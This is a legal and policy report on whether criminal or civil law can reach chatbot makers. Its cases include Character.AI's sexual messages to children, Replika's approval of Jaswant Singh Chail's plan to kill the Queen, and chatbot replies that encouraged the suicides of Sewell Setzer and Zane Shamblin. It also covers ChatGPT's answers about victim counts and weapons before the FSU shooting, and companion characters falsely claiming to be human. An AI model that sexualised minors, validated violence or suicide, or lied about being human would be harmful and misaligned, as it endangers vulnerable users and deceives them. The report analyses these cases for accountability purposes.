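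The child's age would have met the requirement in both British cases. The later messages to the 13-year-old would also have counted as sexual, since the section defines a sexual communication by what a reasonable person would think of it, "regardless of any person's purpose". The other elements of the offence do not fit a chatbot, because a program is not "a person aged 18 or over", "intentionally" requires an intention, and a language model gets no gratification from the messages. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, told the House in March 2026 that the police "do not recognise a chatbot as a person", so there is no perpetrator to pursue (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

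### The user who wrote the character

Someone who creates a character on Character.AI gives it a name, a description and perhaps some sample dialogue. The company's model then writes every reply, and the creator does not see other users' conversations. For most creators, this is a complete answer to a grooming charge. Someone who wrote three lines about a jealous gangster did not communicate with R, did not know she existed and had no purpose concerning her.

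A creator could still commit the offence by using the character as a tool, as Catherine Michael used the nurse who thought she was holding medicine. Suppose a man writes a character with instructions to steer every conversation towards sex and posts the link in a forum for 12-year-olds, and does both because the idea excites him. An English prosecutor could argue that he intentionally communicated with those children through the program, for the purpose described in section 15A. The argument would be new, and the defence would reply that a message he neither wrote nor read is not his communication. I expect the prosecutor would have the stronger argument, since people who set up automated messages are normally responsible for sending them, but no court has decided the point.

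To find such a creator, investigators would need the character's description, the date of each edit and the account behind it, all of which the company holds. In R's case, they would have needed these records for dozens of characters. They might also have found that the creators had little to do with the sexual messages. Elizabeth Malesa, a clinical psychologist in Maryland, told the Post about a 13-year-old patient who explored questions about his identity on a companion app. She said his prompts were "pretty benign", but the conversation quickly turned sexual. Models learn from some pornographic text, so a character can produce sexual messages that its creator never asked for.

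### A company that knew

That leaves the company, and the police had more to ask it about than they seem to have realised. Somebody at Character.AI had written the notice under R's messages in advance, so the company expected its model to produce replies that broke the company's rules. The company also sent the emails inviting R to "jump back in" and decided to admit teenagers. In 2024 its terms set a minimum age of 13, and Apple's App Store rated the app suitable from 12. The Post does not give the age that R entered.

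Even so, neither offence fits. For enticement, American prosecutors would have to show that an employee knowingly persuaded a child, and no employee persuaded R to do anything. The obscenity offence is closer because it covers anyone who knowingly transfers obscene matter to a child, even without a sexual motive, but the sender must know that the child is under 16. If the company's computers held a date of birth and a flagged message but no employee had looked at either, the company is in much the same position as Uber, whose software tracked Elaine Herzberg without any employee knowing.

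In England, section 15A applies to a person "aged 18 or over", which cannot sensibly describe a company. The senior manager rule avoids this problem, but the manager must have acted for sexual gratification. Section 15A does not cover a manager who tolerated the messages for the commercial reason that they kept users on the app. The rule has also applied to sexual offences only since June 2026, too late for either British case.

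The company's knowledge changed over time. The first lawsuit over a child's death came in October 2024. In December 2024 H exchanged emails with a legal representative of the company, who expressed concern about R, and they spoke briefly by phone. Child-safety groups later tested the app with accounts registered to teenagers and found that its characters often raised sex, drugs and self-harm. Character.AI began removing open-ended chat for under-18s on 24 November 2025, almost a year after H's emails. If prosecutors had a suitable offence to charge, they would concentrate on that period. The company would answer that it had brought in a separate, more restricted model for teenagers in the meantime.

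Character.AI's public replies have been brief. Deniz Demir, its head of safety engineering, told the Post that removing the chats was "an extraordinary step for our company" and the right thing to do. The company would not comment on the British family's case or on possible litigation by H, whose lawyers intend to file a complaint. It denies the allegations in the lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer.

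There may soon be no company to charge. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. If no buyer will keep the platform running, the company will close it. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set an auction for 1 December and a court hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December, with Disney as the opening bidder for some of the assets. Bankruptcy does not block a criminal prosecution in the United States, but the company is selling its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, so if it were convicted later, it might have no business and little money.

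### What child-protection staff can still do

An officer who is told that a chatbot wrote the messages should check that it wrote all of them. The chatbot's own answer is not reliable evidence. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking several companion apps in November 2026 whether they were human. One Character.AI character replied that she was, and another, playing Oscar Wilde, said he was "quite human". A character on a different app claimed to be flesh and blood, while others said they were AI. Better evidence comes from the address of the character's page, the pattern of replies (a chatbot answers within seconds at any hour) and, ultimately, the company's own records.

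Police should also find out whether a person contacted the child somewhere else. R also had TikTok and Snapchat, where strangers can message children. H deleted those apps before she knew that anything serious had happened, as most parents would, and may have removed traces of any such contact. If a parent calls before deleting anything, police should tell them to leave the phone as it is, with the apps and accounts in place. If the child sent anyone sexual images, or somebody asked to meet the child, police have an ordinary investigation with a human suspect.

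For the same reason, the child's first interview should follow the usual rules for child witnesses, with open questions that do not suggest answers. Even if a trial looks unlikely, a suspect may turn up later. The interviewer also needs to ask directly about self-harm. R's parents learned from the chat log that she had written about suicide, which made the log extremely useful to her doctor, though it was of little use to the detective.

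A victim advocate at the task force told H to keep assuring R that none of it was her fault. H and R's father then told R's paediatrician, the head of her school and her youth group leader, and R started therapy. At the paediatrician's office, with the doctor there, her parents told R what they had read. She went pale and shook, although all three adults had stressed that she was not in trouble. They agreed that her parents would check her phone regularly, which the doctor presented as protection, not punishment. R's panic attacks eased over the autumn and winter. It is unclear from one case which of these steps helped, but none of them required a suspect.

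In England, section 47 of the Children Act 1989 requires a local authority to make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The section does not specify who or what must be causing the harm, so a teacher or doctor who reads messages like those to the 13-year-old can make a referral to children's social care on the ordinary grounds. This route is narrower in the United States, where state child-protection agencies mainly deal with abuse or neglect by parents and other carers, and a report about a chatbot may not qualify.

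Reports to regulators are less likely to help the individual child. Kidron told the Lords that Ofcom, the British regulator, has no duty to deal with individual complaints. American parents can complain to their state's attorney general. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI, alleging an "uncontrolled experiment" on the state's children. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rules on collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, so R's age may have mattered more to that agency than to the detective.

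### New offences in the United States

The most direct attempt to fill the gap is the GUARD Act, a bill that Senator Josh Hawley and others introduced in October 2025. It would make it a crime to offer a chatbot that does certain things to minors, and prosecutors would have to prove a state of mind only for whoever offers the chatbot. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, and K-12 Dive reported that House members had introduced a companion bill. No vote by the full Senate has been reported since.

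A U.S. Senate committee rewrote the offence in the *GUARD Act* (2026) before sending the bill on. The original covered anyone who designed, developed or made available a chatbot, knowing or recklessly disregarding that it "poses a risk" of soliciting minors into sexual conduct. Almost any general chatbot poses some risk of that. The new version covers only those who make a chatbot publicly available, knowing or recklessly disregarding that it actually engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or erotically describes such conduct to them. The maximum fine rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence, and there is no prison sentence. A second offence covers chatbots that push minors towards suicide or violence.

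In a case like R's, prosecutors would no longer need a sender with a sexual purpose. They would need to prove that Character.AI knew its chatbots were doing this to minors or ignored an obvious danger that they were, and complaints like H's would be the likely evidence. The offence would not have covered most of what happened to the British boy, because affection and criticism of his parents are not sexually explicit. A separate part of the bill covers that conduct by banning AI companions for minors, with civil penalties and compulsory age checks. The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment and could not apply to anything that happened earlier.

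In a competing approach, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package on 5 August 2026 that would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots. The House had passed its own, weaker package in June, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026).

States have moved faster, and by June 2026 eleven had passed chatbot laws, with a twelfth bill awaiting action by Hawaii's governor (Eichen and Leong, 2026). These laws typically require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI, and they add protections for minors. Oregon's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires operators to detect talk of suicide and refer users to crisis services, and it lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York's legislature went further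 in June 2026 and passed a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s, which would let the attorney general seek fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). These measures rely on civil enforcement, so a detective who took a call like H's would pass it to the attorney general's office.

Technology companies have also worked on drafting the state rules. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they are trying to exempt some of their key products.

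### Britain's new powers

In the Lords, Kidron proposed making it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces certain harmful content. One of her amendments, on terrorism and public safety, set a maximum of five years in prison and also punished suppliers who had not assessed the risk. It did not require the supplier to know anything about the content, which avoids the problem of the missing mental element but would make a company guilty over a single output that a determined user had extracted. The GUARD Act's requirement of knowledge or recklessness is fairer to a company that has taken real precautions.

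The government asked the Lords for time and offered a power to make regulations instead. Kidron objected that this amounted to "kicking the problem down the road". The power is now in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The government promised in February 2026 to "move fast", and on 8 December ministers opened a consultation on how to use the power. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can already act against chatbots that search the internet or let users share content. It considers Character.AI to be covered, though no test case has confirmed this. A standalone chatbot that does neither is outside the Act. The government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) proposes to bring such services in, with fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots*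 (2026) notes that ministers are asking only how to close the gap. The consultation runs until 26 January 2027, and regulations are due in Parliament later that year.

The proposals may still miss grooming. They concern illegal content, which the Act defines by reference to criminal offences, including the mental elements of those offences. When an automated tool generated the material, a service must consider the state of mind of whoever can be assumed to control the tool. For a companion chatbot, that is the company, which wants subscribers rather than sexual gratification, so the chatbot's sexual messages to a child might not count as illegal content. The government's announcement mentions child sexual abuse images and encouragement of suicide, which are easier to identify without a human sender, but it does not mention grooming. The Act separately requires services to protect children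 from legal but harmful material, but its definition of the pornography they must keep from children excludes text-only material. Regulations could solve this by describing the messages themselves and making the sender's purpose irrelevant.

### Fiction and role-play

Character.AI calls itself an entertainment platform, and R's mother said her daughter "just wanted to play on a game". A law against erotic descriptions to minors could also apply when a 17-year-old writes a love story with a chatbot's help, although a bookshop can sell the same teenager a novel with a similar scene. The GUARD Act's definition of an AI companion includes a chatbot that presents itself as a "fictional character" if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. This definition would probably exclude a chatbot that teaches history as Cleopatra, but it might include a role-playing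 game with a loyal friend in it.

Civil-liberties groups have made a broader version of this complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the bill's definitions, before the committee narrowed them, were unconstitutionally overbroad and would cover general tools like ChatGPT. The Record reported fears that children would lose homework help and that adults would have to provide identity documents, biometric data or financial details to prove their age. The concern about proving age still applies to the revised text, which requires age verification for every user of an AI companion.

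Exempting fiction would be the wrong remedy, because Mafia Husband was a fictional character and the exemption would cover everything that happened to R. Under existing law, an adult who acts out a sexual assault with an 11-year-old in private messages cannot defend himself by saying it was a story, but a novelist commits no crime when a child happens to read the novel. Unlike the novelist, the adult is writing to a particular child and can continue after the child has refused. R's chatbot wrote to R and continued after R refused, so a law aimed at sexual conversations with minors can cover such chatbots without covering novels.

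In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards to bans and age checks. Parental controls would have helped some families, but H monitored her daughter's phone and the British mother checked her son's computer, and both missed the app for months.

American courts are likely to treat the two halves of the GUARD Act differently. They have long allowed states to keep minors from sexual material that adults may read, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check their visitors' ages. The sexual offence therefore has a fair chance of being upheld. The ban on emotional companions has much weaker support, because in 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech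 from which states could shield children.

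## Chatbots that encouraged killing or suicide

R's mother read the chat log while there was still time to help her daughter. In the cases below, the log became evidence only after the user had died or set out to kill somebody. It is clear who did the act in these cases, but there is a dispute over whether anyone else can be guilty of encouraging it when a program wrote the encouragement.

### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

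Shortly after eight on Christmas morning 2021, a police officer saw a man in a metal mask walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle. The man, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, had a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off and told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. In February 2023 he pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign, an offence under the Treason Act 1842, and to having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill.

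Three weeks before he went to Windsor, Chail joined Replika, an app in which users create an artificial companion and talk to it. He called his companion Sarai, and they exchanged thousands of messages (Durbin, Mackintosh and White, 2023). *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) lists the important messages by date. On 5 December Chail told the chatbot he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. On 17 December he wrote, "I believe my purpose is to assassinate the Queen of the royal family." The chatbot replied, "That's very wise," according to prosecutors at a hearing in July 2023. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right.

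Other replies discouraged Chail from dying. When he said on 11 December that he would probably die, the chatbot answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but then agreed that they would be united in death. Because Chail was asking for both approval and affection, a language model that tends to go along with the user could produce both kinds of answer in one conversation.

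### What the messages proved

Prosecutors hardly needed the messages to prove intent. Chail had told the officer his purpose, and that morning he had sent about thirty people a video in which he said he would assassinate the Queen. He had also kept a journal in a draft email, but it was hard to rely on because he had written in it "I will remove the parts of me lying", and nobody could tell when he had written or rewritten each entry. The chat messages were dated, so they showed more reliably what he was planning as of 17 December and that he was thinking about timing on the 22nd.

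The messages mattered more to the argument about his mental state, on which the court heard six days of psychiatric evidence. On 18 December Chail had written to the chatbot, "You love me because it's your programming", and it replied that it was a robot. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's psychiatrist, found very little sign of psychosis in the chat and thought Chail had always been able to recognise that he was talking to AI. Dr Hafferty, who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, pointed out that the chatbot said the next day that their love was real, and that Chail went on believing he and Sarai would be together after his death.

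The judge agreed with Hafferty that Chail had tested reality and then not accepted the result. He found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas, and that his belief that he was talking to an angel through the app was a delusion. He still held Chail significantly responsible, because Chail had formed the plan earlier in 2021, before he became ill. He took about a sixth off each sentence for the mental disorder. The total was nine years in custody, starting in Broadmoor, and a further five on licence.

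The log also supported Chail's account of why he stopped. In a police interview two months after his arrest, he said that while hiding in the grounds he had remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, and had then walked up to the officer. The judge accepted this. An investigator who copied only the approving messages would have left out the message that Chail said made him stop.

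### Why prosecutors charged only Chail

Psychiatrists on both sides thought the app had probably played some part. Dr Brown, Chail's current doctor, said that a lonely and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement, and Blackwood thought it might have reinforced his intentions. But Chail had started planning months before he joined Replika on 2 December. Some of his applications to the police and the army that spring had been attempts to get close to the royal family. He had searched for "Sandringham Christmas" in September and bought the crossbow on 9 November.

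A human friend who sent the same replies, even at that late date, could have been guilty of a crime. Section 4 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861 makes it a crime to encourage anyone to commit murder, whether or not the encouragement works, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. But the friend would have had to mean it. Chail described himself as a "Sith", one of the villains of *Star Wars*, so a friend could have claimed to think that the whole thing was a game, and a jury would have had to decide whether to believe that.

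Investigators had no human author of Replika's messages to question. Nothing in the judge's remarks suggests that any employee of Luka, the Californian company that makes the app, had read the conversation. In 2021, English law would generally have required one of Luka's directing minds to have wanted a murder for the company to be guilty. The newer senior manager rule would make little difference, since no manager appears to have known about Chail.

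### Sewell Setzer and the ruling on speech

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) recounts the allegations of his mother, Megan Garcia, which the court had to assume were true at that stage of the case. Setzer talked mostly to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her. He withdrew from his family and left the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

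His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. He asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" and the chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king". He killed himself moments later, aged 14.

Garcia has said that the police found Character.AI open on his phone, so they had the last exchange almost at once. From it they learned what he had been doing and that no other person had been in the conversation, which is most of what police need to know about a suicide. No prosecutor brought charges. In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google. Google had supplied the company with computing power and later licensed its technology and rehired the founders.

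The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment, the U.S. Constitution's free-speech guarantee, barred every claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a drinking law on behalf of its young male customers. The chatbot had no rights of its own because it is not a person.

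The company then had to show that the chatbot's output was speech at all. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected speech, but Judge Conway thought it never explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to that example than to a video game, and said she was not prepared to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

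This matters to prosecutors because the First Amendment limits criminal charges as well as civil suits. If a chatbot's words are not speech, those limits do not apply. But one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss does not bind other courts, and this one has drawn serious criticism. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech group, called the analysis cursory and argued that it overlooked the "inherent expressiveness" of language models. According to the Free Speech Center, the company's lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

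FIRE is probably right on this narrow point. A reader can get ideas from a sentence whoever or whatever produced it, and the right to receive ideas belongs to the reader. But even if the output is speech, the company could still lose, because American courts have punished people for their words.

In January 2026 the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed to settle, along with families who had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no appeal will be decided. They did not publish the terms. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* had suggested in 2025 that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope. The settlement doesn't show whether that was right, because companies settle weak cases as well as strong ones.

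### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and became his suicide coach. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it said that Adam had misused ChatGPT and got around its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

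The case has not reached a verdict. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined it with eleven other suits and paused them all until a coordinating judge could take over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the joinder and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

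Another suit concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. At about four in the morning, he told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life. The law-journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes the answer, which included the words "rest easy. king, you did good." This is a clearer example than Sewell's because Shamblin had just said what he was about to do.

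### If a person had written the messages

Michelle Carter of Massachusetts was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, 18, killed himself in July 2014. She had spent days urging him by text message to go through with it. When he broke off the attempt in fear, she told him by phone to go back, and she did not call for help. Nobody recorded the call, so prosecutors proved what she had said with a text message she later sent a friend describing it. In 2017 a judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter.

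Massachusetts had no law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged Carter with ordinary manslaughter, which requires reckless conduct that causes a death. The state's highest court upheld her conviction in 2019 in *Commonwealth v. Carter*. It accepted that her pressure had overcome Roy's will at the moment he wanted to stop, so his own act did not break the chain of causation. It also rejected her free-speech defence because her words were the means of committing the crime.

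A person who sent the last message Shamblin received would have met some of these requirements easily. Words are enough for the conduct element, and the sender would have known that a death was close. Causation would be harder to prove, because Shamblin had announced a decision and the message praised it, whereas Carter had reversed Roy's decision to live. A prosecutor would need the earlier messages to show that the sender had influenced Shamblin over hours or weeks.

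The last reply to Sewell is harder to judge. A person who saw only that exchange might have thought "come home" was part of the story. But Garcia's complaint cites earlier remarks the characters made about suicide, and someone who remembered those would have had good reason to suspect that he meant killing himself.

England's offence is easier to prove because it does not require causation. Under section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961, it is a crime to do an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" suicide, intending to encourage or assist it. The offence can be committed even if nobody dies, and the maximum sentence is 14 years. A person who wrote the message to Shamblin would probably be guilty, unless the jury believed that the writer had given up hope of stopping him and only wanted to comfort him. Whether the writer of the message to Sewell was guilty would depend on what they thought "home"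 meant.

American states vary more. California punishes anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages" a suicide. In Florida, where Sewell lived, deliberately assisting a suicide is manslaughter, but that may not cover encouragement alone. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court heard the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse who had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide as a violation of free speech but kept the ban on assisting it. A Minnesota prosecutor would therefore have to show that a chatbot's messages gave practical help.

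### The incitement test

The general American rule on encouraging crime comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 case in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. A state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker intends to bring about "imminent lawless action" and the words are likely to produce it.

Under the American incitement test, the reply calling Chail's purpose "very wise" would not have been imminent enough, because it came eight days before he went to the castle. The last messages to Sewell and Shamblin came close enough to their deaths to meet that requirement. But suicide is not a crime in American states, so it is not obviously "lawless action", and nobody at either company intended it. Judge Conway did not apply the test because she had not accepted that the chatbot's output was speech.

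Defendants in older cases have done well under the incitement test. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The court found no incitement and no breach of the state's law on encouraging suicide. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* cites decades of similar rulings in favour of other media. These rulings are strong precedents for a novel or a film, but weaker ones for these chats because Osbourne recorded his song for the public, years earlier, and could not have known who was listening. ChatGPT was replying to one man, Shamblin, who had just said he was about to die. *Carter* is closer to Shamblin's case, and the Massachusetts court did not apply the incitement test there.

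### The missing state of mind

If a person had sent the messages in these cases, the words could have supported a charge against them, although it might not always have succeeded. The chatbot cases lack the sender's knowledge or intention. The model had the earlier messages available when it produced the next one, but no court has treated that as knowledge, and probably no employee was reading the conversation.

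Prosecutors could look for recklessness inside the company instead. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If no employee saw the flags, the company can make the argument Uber could have made about its tracking software. The amended complaint of October 2025 may be more useful to a prosecutor because it alleges that OpenAI had loosened its rules on how ChatGPT should handle conversations about suicide. The emails and test results of whoever approved those rules may show what that person expected. OpenAI disputes the family's account.

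Even then, the case would be difficult to bring in Massachusetts. In 2010 the state's highest court held that a company is guilty of involuntary manslaughter only if at least one employee is individually guilty of it, so prosecutors there cannot combine what several people knew. Britain's corporate manslaughter offence would suit these deaths better because it does not require a guilty individual. The company would still argue that the user had freely chosen to die.

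### Why these deaths became civil cases

Police normally investigate a suicide to find out whether anyone else was involved. Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old in the Lebanese family's suit, died after three months of conversations with ChatGPT about suffering and death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his father, says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Such a finding ends the police investigation but does not tell the parents what the cause was.

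In some cases the only obvious defendant is dead. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. If Soelberg had lived, he would have faced a murder charge, and his chats would probably have been evidence about his sanity, as Chail's were.

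The civil suits also avoid the problem of proving a guilty state of mind. Strict product liability requires that a defective product caused harm, regardless of what the maker knew or wanted. Negligence requires that the company failed to take reasonable care. Judge Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in its design, such as the absence of age checks, rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. She also held that by releasing the app the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A plaintiff must show that the case is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required of a prosecutor.

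Several of the families are nevertheless using criminal law in their civil suits. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim can establish negligence. The petition to join the California cases lists four suits that rely on the state's crime of encouraging suicide, and Shamblin's also relies on manslaughter. Garcia relied on a Florida crime of simulating sexual activity live online for a child under 16. Conway let that claim proceed because neither side had properly argued whether the chats amounted to simulated sex, so the ruling gives the claim little support. The California claims face an obstacle because the crime of encouraging suicide requires acting "deliberately". If a jury decides that a company deliberately encouraged a suicide, prosecutors will find it harder to say that the crime cannot apply.

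Government lawyers have mostly brought civil cases too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced against the company on 14 October 2026. The main exception is Florida, which began a criminal investigation after the shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

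### Records that the police did not have

In an American civil suit, each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The lawyers who asked for the California suits to be joined expected to question at least 20 company staff and review terabytes of electronic records. Discovery had begun in some of the cases by February 2026, since the judge told the parties to keep discussing whether the answers were adequate.

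A phone contains the conversation but does not show whether the company's systems flagged the messages, what happened to the flags, or what earlier tests and complaints had revealed about the same behaviour. There is no sign that the police asked for this information after Sewell's death or Adam's. They had no suspect and no clear offence, which makes it difficult to persuade a judge to order a company to produce its files. The families had to sue first, and the 377 flagged messages became public through their complaint.

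Discovery can also be painful for the family. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial service. Nor does discovery always make records public. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that Character Technologies had kept her from seeing her son's last words by claiming that they were trade secrets. Her complaint already quoted an exchange from moments before his death, so the dispute was presumably over the company's fuller copy. Because the case settled, there would be no trial at which the rest would come out.

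A settlement does not bind prosecutors, and in the federal courts of Florida and California a grand jury subpoena for documents overrides a secrecy order in a civil case. Detectives can therefore still obtain what the families' lawyers obtained, if the company has kept it. They should ask for the whole chat log, because a complaint quotes the messages that help the plaintiff, and a criminal jury would also have to see any in which the chatbot told the user to get help.

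## Advice to a gunman: Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida's prosecutors already had a chat log from the murder case against Phoenix Ikner when they opened an investigation of OpenAI. The state accuses Ikner, a student, of opening fire near the student union of Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025. The gunman killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded six other people. Ikner is the stepson of a local sheriff's deputy, and investigators say he used her former service weapon, according to *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder (Newsday, 2025).

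The officers who investigated R's messages stopped when they learned that a program had written them. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, knew from the start that a program had written the advice to the gunman, and he investigated whether its maker, OpenAI, had committed a crime.

### What the log contains

Prosecutors have put more than 200 AI messages into evidence against Ikner, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. Some of them became public in April 2026. WPTV lists questions from the hours before the shooting about suicide, when the student union is busiest, how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. Perry (2026) also reports a question about how Florida punishes school shooters in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI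 chatbots that contribute to crimes*.

The replies matter more to a case against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later civil suit, quotes several. ChatGPT said that "fewer victims can still lead to national coverage" if the attack took place at an elementary school or a major college. It described Friday evenings at the union as "notably active". When asked about loading one type of ammunition into another type of gun, it warned that this could damage the gun or hurt the shooter, then mentioned a "niche" product for converting the ammunition. The complaint alleges that, minutes before the shooting, ChatGPT explained how to operate the Glock.

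Some of these extracts are weaker evidence than they look. The state's civil lawyers took them from a lawsuit by one victim's widow, not from the prosecutors' copy of the log. The answer about Friday evenings does not match the day of the shooting, which was a Thursday. Part of the Glock answer, to keep a finger off the trigger until ready to shoot, is standard advice in gun-safety courses. The sequence is more damaging than any single reply. Less than a day before the attack, according to the complaint, Ikner asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU. Somebody who had read all his questions in order would probably have been alarmed by then.

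Jack Campbell, the state attorney prosecuting Ikner, has declined to discuss the messages before trial, but he told WPTV that a suspect's conversations with a chatbot often show what the suspect was doing and thinking. Campbell needs only Ikner's questions, because they can help prove that Ikner planned the killings, whether a person or a machine answered them.

### The subpoena

On 21 April 2026 Uthmeier announced that his department's Office of Statewide Prosecution had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said there was "nothing new" about holding companies criminally liable, but that the state was entering "uncharted territory" with AI, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

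Florida has brought homicide charges against a company before. In 1999 prosecutors charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance firm, with 110 counts each of third-degree murder and manslaughter over the crash of a ValuJet airliner in the Everglades. Its workers had handled the oxygen generators that caught fire in the hold. The firm pleaded no contest to a hazardous-waste charge in 2001 and prosecutors dropped the rest, so the homicide charges never reached a jury. But SabreTech's own employees had done the work and signed the paperwork, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote to Ikner.

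The prosecutors therefore need to find a person at OpenAI who had a guilty state of mind, and they used the first subpoena mostly to look for people who might have had one. The Florida Attorney General's Office describes the subpoena's contents in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

It demands all policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others, from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026. These would show what OpenAI expected to happen in conversations like Ikner's. If a policy required a question about victim numbers to go to a human reviewer, and no reviewer saw it, that would be evidence of negligence. If the policy instead let ChatGPT answer such questions as long as the user announced no plan, then somebody had decided to allow the replies, and prosecutors could ask who. Neither policy would show that anyone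 wanted a shooting.

"Training materials" could mean manuals for staff, which show what reviewers knew to look for, or instructions for training the model, which show what its designers wanted it to answer. The office's wording suggests manuals, but Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) describes the subpoenas as covering the training of the language model. If OpenAI read the request as covering only staff manuals, the prosecutors would miss the design documents, which are probably more useful.

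The same demand covers threats of self-harm, which is relevant because Ikner had asked about suicide. According to Action News Jax, OpenAI says its models repeatedly encouraged the suspects in the Florida cases to seek real-world support. That counts in the company's favour, but it also gives investigators a reason to ask whether a human reviewer ever received a conversation because it showed signs of suicide risk, since that reviewer might also have read the questions about victims.

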